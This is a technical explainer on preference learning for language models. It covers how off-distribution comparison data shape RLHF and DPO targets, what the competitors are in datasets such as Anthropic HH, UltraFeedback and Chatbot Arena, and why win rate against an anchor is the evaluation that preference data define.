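# Off-Distribution Preference Data: Training on Competitors' Outputs Instead of Samples from the Target Distribution

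## How preference data are made and whose outputs they contain

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. The trainer collects two responses to the same prompt, an annotator marks the better one, and training on many thousands of these judgements changes what the model tends to write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists preference learning among the main methods of post-training (the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text), alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

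The two responses in a comparison often come from a source other than the model being trained, such as an older copy of it, a different model, or a person. Preference data are off-distribution when the responses come from a different distribution than the one the trainer wants the model to end up with. A public preference dataset is off-distribution for nearly anyone who downloads it, because the responses came from someone else's models.

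### Training with samples and training without them

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. It assigns these probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy.

Ordinary training uses maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to make the sum of log π(y|x) over a set of example responses as large as possible. Suppose 100 people answer a prompt, 70 with response A and 30 with response B. The sum 70 log π(A) + 30 log π(B) is largest at π(A) = 0.7, so the model learns to give A 70% of the time. Because the model learns to match the frequencies in its examples, the choice of examples determines the goal. A trainer who wants a model that answers like careful doctors needs answers from careful doctors.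 Maximum likelihood works in this case because the trainer can collect those answers, which are samples from the target distribution.

In preference learning the trainer has no such samples. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make this contrast the starting point of their analysis: the trainer has only outputs from "competitors" and a label for each pair. A competitor here is any generator whose outputs go up for comparison. The word does not refer to a rival company, and quite often the competitor is the very model in training, or a copy of it from last week. Zhang and Ranganath define the distribution behind a preference dataset by four parts:

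1. a prompt distribution, p(x);
2. competitor 0, p(y₀|x), which generates one response;
3. competitor 1, p(y₁|x), which generates the other;
4. a preference label, p(ℓ|x, y₀, y₁), with ℓ = 1 if the annotator prefers y₁ and ℓ = 0 if the annotator prefers y₀.

The trainer chooses the prompts and the two competing texts, and annotators label which one they prefer. The trainer can influence the labels by hiring different annotators or rewriting their instructions, but cannot directly set the probability that annotators prefer one text to the other.

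The two competitors can be the same distribution, as when one model answers each prompt twice. Zhang and Ranganath note that this is common in open datasets. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use μ(y|x) for the distribution from which the compared responses come. The term "sampling distribution" usually refers to μ alone, without the prompts and labels.

The four-part definition leaves out the choice of which responses annotators compare. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the common procedure as generating a few responses to each prompt, then having annotators label either one pair or every pair, which is six pairs for four responses. A trainer with a limited budget can also generate a larger pool and send only selected pairs to the annotators, in which case the labelled responses may not be typical of the models that generated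 them.

### From comparisons to a trained model

To turn labels into something a model can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response one score r(x,y) and ties preferences to score differences:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the preference probabilities.

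The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than a consistent ranking of responses. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, which gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so the odds of A over C must be 3.5 and the probability must be 3.5/4.5 ≈ 0.78. If annotators preferred A to C only 65% of the time, their preferences would still rank the three responses consistently, but they would violate the model. Cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, also violate it.

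A reward model is a network that learns these scores from the comparisons. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Writing y_w for the response that won and y_l for the one that lost, the trainer minimises

−E[ log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) ]

where E is the average over the dataset. The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the scores to train the policy. It maximises

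E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π(·|x)

The first term is the average score of responses the policy generates. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy π_ref, normally the model at the start of this stage. The penalty is the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref), weighted by β. This divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses.

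For any fixed score function, the best policy π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Suppose π_ref produces two responses equally often and annotators prefer the first 60% of the time, so that the scores differ by log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. With β = 1, the best policy produces the first response 60% of the time. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the ratio of the first response to the second becomes 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, and the policy produces the first about 98% of the time.

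In RLHF, the reward model is trained on responses drawn from a distribution μ, then used to score responses drawn from the policy π. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write that one reason for the KL penalty is to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate.

The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the best policy to express the score through the policy: r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses score differences between responses to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

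−E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

The implicit reward of a response is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Minimising the DPO loss raises the implicit reward of winners relative to losers. In the example with two responses, given enough labels, DPO arrives at the same policies as RLHF, 60% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. But the DPO loss is averaged only over the dataset, so the policy doesn't have to generate any responses during training.

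In the original recipe, both responses come from π_ref, so μ and the starting model are identical. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged that people would rather reuse public datasets than collect their own. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, they suggest first fine-tuning on the winning responses and using the result as π_ref, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. Song and colleagues point out that some later theoretical papers assume μ equals π_ref, while others allow any μ.

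### On-policy, off-policy, online, offline

Writers often merge the distinction between on-policy and off-policy data with the one between online and offline training. On-policy data are responses from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy data are responses from any other source, including an older version of that model. Offline training uses a set of comparisons fixed before training starts, while online training adds new comparisons during training.

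Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, distinguish online from on-policy training by F, the number of times during T training steps that the current model writes new responses and the trainer collects labels for them. Training is offline when F = 1, online when F is larger, and on-policy only when F = T. In a run of 600 steps with F = 2, the model writes one batch at the start and another at step 300. Just before step 300, it is still learning from responses it wrote nearly 300 steps earlier, so the training is online but most of its data are off-policy.

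Offline preference data can start on-policy and become off-policy as the model trains. In the offline setting of *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), every response comes from the starting policy π₀, and nothing the model learns afterwards affects the data, so the data fit the model less well with every update. Many other datasets are off-policy from the start. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) observes that preference datasets often take their candidate responses from a fixed process that has no connection to the current model. Data collection can also be online and wholly off-policy, as when a developer buys new comparisons every week between two models that someone else built.

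The terms "online" and "offline" are confusing because papers use them differently. *Humanline* (2025) follows the common shorthand of using "online" to mean online and on-policy, and "offline" to mean offline and off-policy. Song and colleagues call RLHF "online" even when its comparisons are fixed, because the policy generates responses during training and the reward model scores them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves "online RLHF" for the collection of additional preference data. Two papers can therefore both report that online methods beat offline ones, based on quite different experiments. It is safest to check separately who wrote the responses and when they were labeled.

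### The competitors in four datasets

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from the current policy, the initial policy, various baselines and the people who had written the posts. An appendix counts the labels for each pair of sources, and the counts for the final reward model total about 64,700. Roughly 28,200 of these (44%) compare the post author's own summary with another summary. Another 26,800 compare two samples from the same policy, and the remaining 9,600 or so compare samples from two different policies.

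Fewer than a quarter of the pairs contain a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. None contains a summary from the final policies, which could be trained only once the reward model existed. Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for choosing the sources and picked what seemed best at the time.

The Anthropic dataset consists of conversations. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers write messages to a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Nearly all replies came from models with 52 billion parameters, in three phases:

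- The base data, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, came from a single model that Anthropic had trained to behave as though it had a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues.
- For the next 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, the same model typically wrote 16 candidates, and a reward model trained on the base data selected the reply to show.
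- The last 22,000, all for helpfulness, came from RLHF-trained models that the team replaced roughly every week for five weeks.

Only the last phase is online in Xu and colleagues' sense, and it makes up under a fifth of the helpfulness data. The harmlessness workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. In both tasks the chosen reply stayed in the conversation, so the next prompt contained a competitor's output. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, while harmlessness conversations tended to get worse. In a dialogue dataset, the choice of competitors partly determines the prompts, although the four-part definition treats the two as separate choices.

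UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains responses from 17 models, scored by GPT-4 rather than by people. Four models, drawn at random from the pool, answered each of 63,967 prompts taken from six public datasets. The pool ran from GPT-4 and Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. Each model's instructions also included a randomly chosen principle to vary the answers further, so these are not quite the responses the models would give by default. GPT-4 should have answered about 15,000 of the prompts under random sampling, and it graded those answers alongside three from other models. Cui and colleagues used a wide pool because they wanted to keep a reward model from associating one writing style with quality. If the model being trained is not among the 17, every response is off-policy from the first step.

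Chatbot Arena is a public website for ranking models, and its votes are also preference data. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported around 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above 3 million. The platform chooses which models compete and does not sample them evenly. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar performance, where the ranking was least certain. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform also changes its sampling weights as models join and leave.

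The Arena team fits one Bradley–Terry score to each model, so a vote on two particular texts counts as evidence about everything those two models write. To make the scores reflect all pairs of models equally, the team weights each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair. A vote on a pair shown 1% of the time therefore counts five times as much as a vote on a pair shown 5% of the time.

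Newer open recipes differ widely in how much they use the trained model's own outputs. *Tulu 3* (2024) mixed responses from the model about to undergo DPO with responses from other models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference data for a reasoning model that include none of that model's own outputs. Every winning response comes from Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, and every losing one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. This recipe builds on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), in which the larger model's response is always labeled the winner. The trainer therefore fixes all four parts of the distribution, including the labels, which annotators normally determine.

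*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese open-model project, instead uses pairs written entirely by the model being trained. Before DPO starts, the fine-tuned model answers each prompt four times, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores the answers. The best and worst become the pair, unless one is more than one and a half times as long as the other. The pairs still aren't ordinary samples from the model, because the selection discards middling answers.

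## The target distribution and why there are no samples from it

Researchers mean different things by the "target distribution" of preference learning. Some mean the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Others mean a distribution implied by annotators' choices, or an ideal language model assumed to underlie those choices. These targets can differ widely even for the same comparisons.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Annotators prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and A to C four times in five. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences exactly, with exp(r) equal to 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The starting model writes A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, so it writes the best response least often.

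### The policy that maximises the RLHF objective

In RLHF the target is the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, usually written π*. In full, its formula is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Z(x) is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) contains a short proof that no policy does better. For one prompt, the RLHF objective is the average of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. Moving the score inside the logarithm turns this into β times the average of log[π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / π(y|x)]. The top of that fraction is Z(x)π*(y|x), so the objective equals

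β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no effect on the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the unique best policy.

In the example with β = 1, multiplying the starting probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 by 4, 2 and 1 gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. These add up to Z = 1.6, and dividing each by 1.6 gives the probabilities under π*. For any other β, the multipliers are 4, 2 and 1, each raised to the power 1/β.

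| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| π*, β = 2 | 16.3% | 34.7% | 49.0% |
| π*, β = 1 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| π*, β = 0.5 | 47.1% | 35.3% | 17.6% |
| π*, β = 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

At β = 1, the optimal policy π* still gives the worst response more often than the best one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference policy π_ref supports. A response that π_ref never produces has zero probability under π*, whatever its score.

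*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes π* as a generalised Bayesian update, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. The same formula applies when the reward comes from a program that checks answers. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the odds of a right answer at β = 0.5 are e², or about 7.4, times the odds under π_ref.

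Zhang and Ranganath write this target in terms of preferences by replacing r(x,y) with the average log-odds that annotators prefer y to a response from competitor 0. Under Bradley–Terry, changing competitor 0 shifts this average by the same amount for every y, so π* doesn't change. In the example, A's average is log 2 above B's whichever competitor is used. If preferences violate Bradley–Terry, the choice of competitor can change the target.

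### The distribution that annotators' choices imply

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) treats preference learning as estimating a probability distribution. It assumes that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* over responses and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability p*(y₁)/[p*(y₁) + p*(y₂)]. This assumption, the Luce choice rule, is the Bradley–Terry model with exp(r) proportional to p*. In the example, p* is 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 57%, 29% and 14%.

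Dumoulin and colleagues prove that the reward-model loss is lowest when exp(r) is proportional to p*. The proof requires that annotators follow the Luce rule and that every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data, but not that the responses come from p*. To illustrate this, they simulated an annotator who liked numbers near −2.5 and 2.5, and drew 32,768 pairs uniformly from the range −10 to 10. A small network trained on the annotator's labels recovered both peaks, even though they were absent from the distribution of the pairs.

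p* does not depend on the starting model π_ref, whereas the RLHF target π* is proportional to π_ref · (p*)^(1/β). In the example, no value of β makes the two targets equal. The closest match is near β = 0.4, where the probabilities under π* are about 58%, 31% and 11%.

It is less clear that a language model should aim for p*, and Dumoulin and colleagues don't assume it should. One difficulty is that a long text has a lower probability than a short one simply because it contains more tokens. They trained a model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities to simulate an annotator. The model would almost never write a short sentence, yet under the Luce rule the simulated annotator preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time. Raising each probability to the power of one over the number of tokens, to correct for length, cut this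 to about 5%.

Annotators who disagree are a problem too. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot, with nobody recording who gave which label. A model trained on the pooled labels learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wants. Suppose the first annotator's p* is 90% iced, 9% lukewarm and 1% hot, and the second's is the reverse. If each supplies half the labels, the preferences between any two options split close to 50–50, and the fitted distribution assigns lukewarm coffee a probability of about a third.

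The same thing happened with text. When half the labels came from a simulated annotator who liked short sentences and half from one who liked long ones, the trained model wrote many medium-length sentences. This failure did not occur when all the labels came from a single simulated annotator who liked both. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss still targets the pooled distribution, but that distribution no longer describes any annotator's preferences.

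### An ideal model behind the preferences

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) begins with the target and works towards the data. It assumes that an ideal language model t(y|x) exists, and that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

t(y₁|x)^γ / [t(y₁|x)^γ + t(y₂|x)^γ]

The number γ controls how strongly differences in the ideal model's probabilities affect the choices. Setting γ = 1 gives the Luce rule, and t in the example is again 57%, 29% and 14%. With γ = 0.5, the same preferences imply that t is 76%, 19% and 5%. γ cannot be determined from comparisons alone, because every γ has a matching t that predicts the same labels. The trainer has to choose γ, much as an RLHF trainer has to choose β.

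*Beyond RLHF* objects to the RLHF target mainly because of how the policy behaves as data accumulate. If β stays fixed, the policy remains tied to π_ref however many comparisons the trainer collects. If β shrinks to zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which is bad for a language model that should give varied answers. The paper suggests adding a reward for entropy (spreading probability over many responses), so that with enough data the policy approaches t.

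For this method and two others, the paper proves that KL(t ‖ π) falls at least as fast as a constant divided by n, the number of comparisons. The proofs assume that the trainer chooses from a finite set of policies that contains t, and that scores are bounded. They also assume that the competitors' responses cover t well enough that a score accurate on those responses is also accurate on t's.

In a summarisation test with Pythia 6.9B, an older open model, GPT-4 preferred the entropy method's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, compared with 82% for ordinary RLHF. This small gain is weak evidence for the assumption about annotators, since a method can produce good summaries even if annotators' choices don't reflect an ideal model.

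### Why the trainer cannot sample the target

All of these targets depend on preferences the trainer hasn't learned yet. Before collecting comparisons, the trainer doesn't know r, so there is no π* to sample from. The same goes for p* and t.

Knowing the scores exactly would not be enough to sample from π*. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The trainer can compute how much more likely one response is than another, because Z(x) cancels, but that doesn't provide a way to generate responses at the right frequencies. *Beyond RLHF* describes sampling from a distribution known only through its scores as intractable in general. Tasks with checkable answers have this problem too, even though their rewards are known from the start. Rejection sampling can approximate π* by generating many responses from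 another model and discarding most of the low-scoring ones, but it needs a score function.

Maximum likelihood minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which is an average over responses from π*, so it needs samples from the target. RLHF avoids this by minimising the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which is an average over responses from the policy. The trainer can sample as many of those as compute allows, but needs a score for each one.

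Many trainers also pay people to write example answers, but these are samples of how the writers write, which may fall well short of what they would prefer to read. Judging is often easier than writing. A reader can tell which of two proofs is clearer without being able to write either. *Beyond RLHF* uses this "generator-verifier gap" to argue that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy.

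The distribution p* is a partial exception. Dumoulin and colleagues cite psychologists who sampled from people's implicit preference distributions by using the people's choices as steps in an algorithm. The experimenter shows someone a current item and a new one, keeps whichever the person chooses, and repeats. If the person follows the Luce rule and the experimenter proposes new items symmetrically, the kept items eventually appear with the frequencies in p*. But every step requires a human judgement, and sampling long texts this way would take a huge number of them.

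### What comparisons of other responses can identify

A trainer without target samples can still learn how responses score relative to one another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out exactly what the score means in one case. Suppose that for each prompt the winner comes from a distribution p+ and the loser comes independently from another distribution p−. The learned score is then

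r(x,y) = log [ p+(y|x) / p−(y|x) ]

plus a constant for each prompt. The proof is short. The data contain y as the winner and y′ as the loser with probability p+(y)p−(y′), and the reverse with probability p+(y′)p−(y). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that y beats y′, which under Bradley–Terry are exp(r(y) − r(y′)). The formula above produces exactly these odds.

A trainer can arrange this independence by having a strong model write every winner and a weak model write every loser, as in the Olmo 3 recipe. Suppose the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and the weak model writes them with probabilities 20%, 30% and 50%. The scores are then log 3 ≈ 1.10 for A, 0 for B and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for C. They measure how much more typical each response is of the strong model than of the weak one. Any response that both models write equally often scores 0, however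 good it is, so the score is useful to the extent that the differences between the models are differences in quality.

In ordinary annotation, winners and losers are not independent, because whether a response wins depends on the response it is paired with. Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally likely, and annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and pick at random when the two texts are identical. A quarter of the pairs are A against A and half are A against B, so A makes up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% of the winners and 35% of the losers. The log-ratio formula gives odds of A over B of (0.65/0.35)² ≈ 3.4, or a preference of about 78%. A reward model trained on the pairs learns the correct 80%, because the pairs record which responses were compared.

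So the log-ratio formula can fail even when Bradley–Terry holds. Pukdee and colleagues warn about a different situation, in which someone creates the winner by editing the loser. The strong dependence between the two responses suggests that Bradley–Terry itself may not fit the data.

The converse of their theorem is that whenever Bradley–Terry holds, some pair of independent distributions produces the same preferences. Pukdee and colleagues construct such a pair by drawing losers from any distribution μ that covers all the responses, and winners from a distribution proportional to μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)). The winners' distribution is π* with μ as the reference policy and β = 1. In the three-response example, with the starting model as μ, the winners would be 25% A, 37.5% B and 37.5% C. Annotating pairs of the starting model's responses produces winners with different frequencies.

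The log-ratio also appears in noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010 as a method for learning a distribution. The method trains a classifier to distinguish real data from noise drawn from a known distribution. When data and noise are equally common, the ideal classifier's log-odds are log(p_data/p_noise), and adding the known log p_noise gives log p_data.

Noise-contrastive estimation can recover its target distribution because it has samples from that distribution. Preference learning has no samples from its target. It uses winners in place of data and losers in place of noise, so adding log p− to the score recovers at most log p+, the log density of the competitors' winning responses.

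### What target samples would add

Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, study a learner who sees n pairs of samples from an unknown distribution, with a label showing which sample in each pair has the higher probability under that distribution. From samples alone, the error in the estimated parameters falls in proportion to 1/√n. With noiseless labels it can fall in proportion to 1/n, so 100 times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

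The simplest case is a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. The sample with the higher probability is the one closer to the centre, so each label shows which side of the pair's midpoint the centre is on. The centre must therefore be between the highest midpoint known to be below it and the lowest midpoint known to be above it. The gap between these two midpoints shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of pairs. With a standard deviation of 1 and 1,000 pairs, the gap averages about 0.0035. The average of all 2,000 samples, which ignores the labels, has a standard error of about 0.022.

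Jourdan and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate, except by factors that depend on the problem and its dimension. Their assumptions are restrictive: the distribution must be continuous and belong to a known family, the labels must contain no errors, and preferences must provide some information about the parameters in every direction. Normal distributions with known covariance and Laplace distributions with known scale meet these conditions. The paper leaves discrete distributions, such as those over language model outputs, as an open problem.

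Most of the benefit disappears with noisy Bradley–Terry labels. The error still falls as 1/√n, with a modest theoretical improvement in the constant, and in simulations with bell curves, the method that used noisy labels did worse than the one that ignored them. Reliable labels would narrow the estimate most for pairs of samples that are about equally probable, but noisy labels for those pairs are close to random.

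Jourdan and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume that the samples in a fixed preference dataset come from the target distribution. They suggest that the assumption describes the end point of a process in which a model repeatedly trains on preferences between its own outputs and converges to the target. They do not claim that their estimator is ready for training language models.

Their 1/n rate is also much stronger than the 1/n rate in *Beyond RLHF*, because the two rates apply to different errors. *Beyond RLHF* bounds a KL divergence, which for small errors is roughly proportional to the square of the parameter error, so a KL divergence of order 1/n corresponds to the ordinary parameter error of order 1/√n.

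### Treating winners as target samples

A tempting shortcut is to throw away the losers and fine-tune on the winners by maximum likelihood, as if they were samples from the target. With enough data and a flexible model, this reproduces the distribution of the winners. If both competitors are the same distribution μ, that distribution is

p_win(y|x) = 2 μ(y|x) s(x,y)

where s(x,y) is the average probability that annotators prefer y to a fresh response from μ. The factor of 2 is there because y can appear as either member of the pair. Since s is at most 1, one round of fine-tuning on winners can at most double the probability of any response. An excellent answer that μ gives once in a thousand tries will appear at most twice in a thousand. The probability under π* has no such cap, because a small β can make a rare response common.

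Zhang and Ranganath evaluate this shortcut by its win rate, the measure that they argue preference data support. Here that is the probability that annotators prefer the fine-tuned model's response to one from μ. They show that it equals

0.5 + 2 Var[s(x,y)]

for a single prompt, with the variance taken over responses from μ. For several prompts, the win rate is the average of this quantity. The derivation takes three steps:

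1. The win rate is the average of s over the winners. Since the winners' distribution is 2μs, this equals twice the average of s² over μ.
2. The average of s over μ is 0.5, because two responses from the same distribution are equally likely to win.
3. The average of s² is the variance plus the square of the average, which is Var[s] + 0.25. Doubling it gives 0.5 + 2 Var[s].

In the example with two equally likely responses, where A beats B 80% of the time, s is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. The fine-tuned model answers A 65% of the time. Both values of s are 0.15 from the average, so the variance is 0.0225 and the win rate is 0.545. A model that always answered A would have a win rate of 0.65. More data would not raise the fine-tuned model's win rate to 0.65, because a perfectly trained model still copies the 35% of winners that are B.

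The gain comes entirely from variation in quality among the competitor's responses. If annotators like all of them equally, the variance is zero and fine-tuning on winners produces no gain. The gain is largest when labels are noiseless and no two responses tie. The winner is then the better of two sampled responses, and it beats a third two times in three.

The shortcut also does poorly in the three-response example, where the starting model serves as both competitors. Fine-tuning on winners raises the probability of A from 10% to only 14.6% and leaves C at 50.4%. The resulting model's win rate against the starting model is 0.522, compared with 0.559 for the RLHF target with β = 1, 0.644 for p*, and 0.73 for a model that always answers A.

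## Win rate against a competitor as the goal the data define

The same comparisons are compatible with several targets, so a trainer needs a way to tell which of two trained models is better. Zhang and Ranganath set two conditions for an evaluation based on preference data and prove that only a form of win rate against a chosen competitor, called the anchor, meets both.

### The conditions and the proof

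An evaluation here is a function φ that returns one number for a model, given the prompts, the annotators' preference probabilities and the anchor.

Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, with one prompt x, a model that always answers y, and an anchor that always answers y₀. Here φ must equal h(p(y ≻ y₀ | x)) for some strictly increasing function h, so a response that beats y₀ more often must score higher. An evaluation without this property could reward a model for writing only responses that annotators reject.

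Prevalence-consistency covers mixtures of simple cases, and has three parts:

- **The model's outputs.** If a model behaves like model 1 with probability a and like model 2 otherwise, its score is a times model 1's score plus (1 − a) times model 2's. This makes each response count as often as the model writes it.
- **The prompts.** If 30% of prompts are about code and 70% about cooking, the score is 30% of the score on code plus 70% of the score on cooking.
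- **The anchor.** If the anchor is a mixture of two competitors, the score is the matching weighted average of the scores against each.

Proposition 3.3 in their paper says that φ meets both conditions if and only if

φ = E[ h( p(y ≻ y₀ | x) ) ]

where the average is over prompts, the model's responses y and the anchor's responses y₀. Zhang and Ranganath call this the h-win rate. With h(p) = p it is the ordinary win rate.

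The proof works because any model with finitely many possible responses is a mixture of models that each give one fixed response. Take the earlier example in which annotators prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and A to C four times in five. Suppose the model writes A and C half the time each, while the anchor writes B three-quarters of the time and C otherwise. The condition on outputs splits φ into a half share for "always A" and a half share for "always C". The condition on the anchor then splits each half again, which gives

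0.375 h(2/3) + 0.125 h(4/5) + 0.375 h(1/3) + 0.125 h(1/2)

Each term is now a simple case, so preference-consistency determines its value. With h(p) = p, the total is about 0.54. Handling several prompts requires one more split at the start. Conversely, any average of this kind meets both conditions.

One common check on trained models, how often a reward model ranks the winner above the loser in a fixed set of pairs, does not meet the conditions. This accuracy weights each pair by its frequency in the dataset, even if the trained model would almost never write either response.

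### What h changes

The theorem leaves the choice of h open, and different choices can rank the same two models differently. Suppose model M beats the anchor 60% of the time on every prompt, while model N beats the anchor 99% of the time on half the prompts and 15% on the other half.

| h(p) | Model M | Model N | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (ordinary win rate) | 0.60 | 0.57 | M |
| log p | −0.51 | −0.95 | M |
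| logit, log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.41 | 1.43 | N |

The logarithm and the logit both penalise responses that rarely win, but the logit also gives a large bonus for near-certain wins, and that bonus puts N ahead.

Under Bradley–Terry, the best unrestricted policy is the same for every h and every anchor, because it gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt. In practice, a KL penalty and the model's limits restrict the policy, so the choice of h still affects what it learns.

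The evaluator has to apply h to each pair's preference probability before averaging. Squaring the model's win rate on each prompt and then averaging would break the condition on outputs.

The same h also applies to every prompt, so a 90% preference between two drug dosages counts as much as a 90% preference between two ways of phrasing a birthday message. This matters for some of the objections below.

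### Evaluators who care about rare disasters

The averaging conditions exclude an evaluator who gives extra weight to a model's worst responses. For example, suppose every response from a cautious model beats the anchor 55% of the time. For a bolder model, 97% of responses beat it 60% of the time, but the other 3% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. The bolder model has the higher win rate, 0.58 against 0.55, but someone deploying a model to millions of people might still want the cautious one.

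*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains for this kind of evaluator, using a measure called conditional value at risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this measure as the average over the worst fraction of responses. Over the worst 5%, the cautious model scores 0.55 and the bolder one about 0.25. This evaluator is not linear, because a linear one would give the bolder model 0.97 × 0.60 + 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.58.

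*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) starts from a method that learns a separate cost from judgements of harmfulness and limits the average cost. The paper argues that such a limit is often inadequate for rare, severe harms. It instead requires the policy's cost to be stochastically smaller than the reference policy's, meaning that the policy is no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given cost level.

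Linearity has a respectable defence. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) connects it to the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, which says that someone who prefers model P to model Q should still prefer P after both are mixed with the same share of a third model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that complete, transitive, continuous and independent preferences over models amount to maximising an average value of responses. A disaster can still count heavily in such an average if its value is low enough. Even in the example above, h = log puts the cautious model ahead, at −0.60 against −0.63.

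But h depends only on the preference probability. Annotators may reject both an obvious spelling mistake and a dangerous medical error almost every time, so no choice of h can penalize one much more than the other. This seems a more serious problem for win rate than linearity.

### How much a preference matters

Whitfill and Slocum formalize this problem as an impossibility theorem. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers would give the same labels, so any algorithm that uses only the labels must choose the same model for both, and that model will be the wrong one for one of them.

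Win rate meets Zhang and Ranganath's conditions, but this theorem still applies to it. The conditions specify how to combine the preferences in the data, and the data do not record how much each preference matters.

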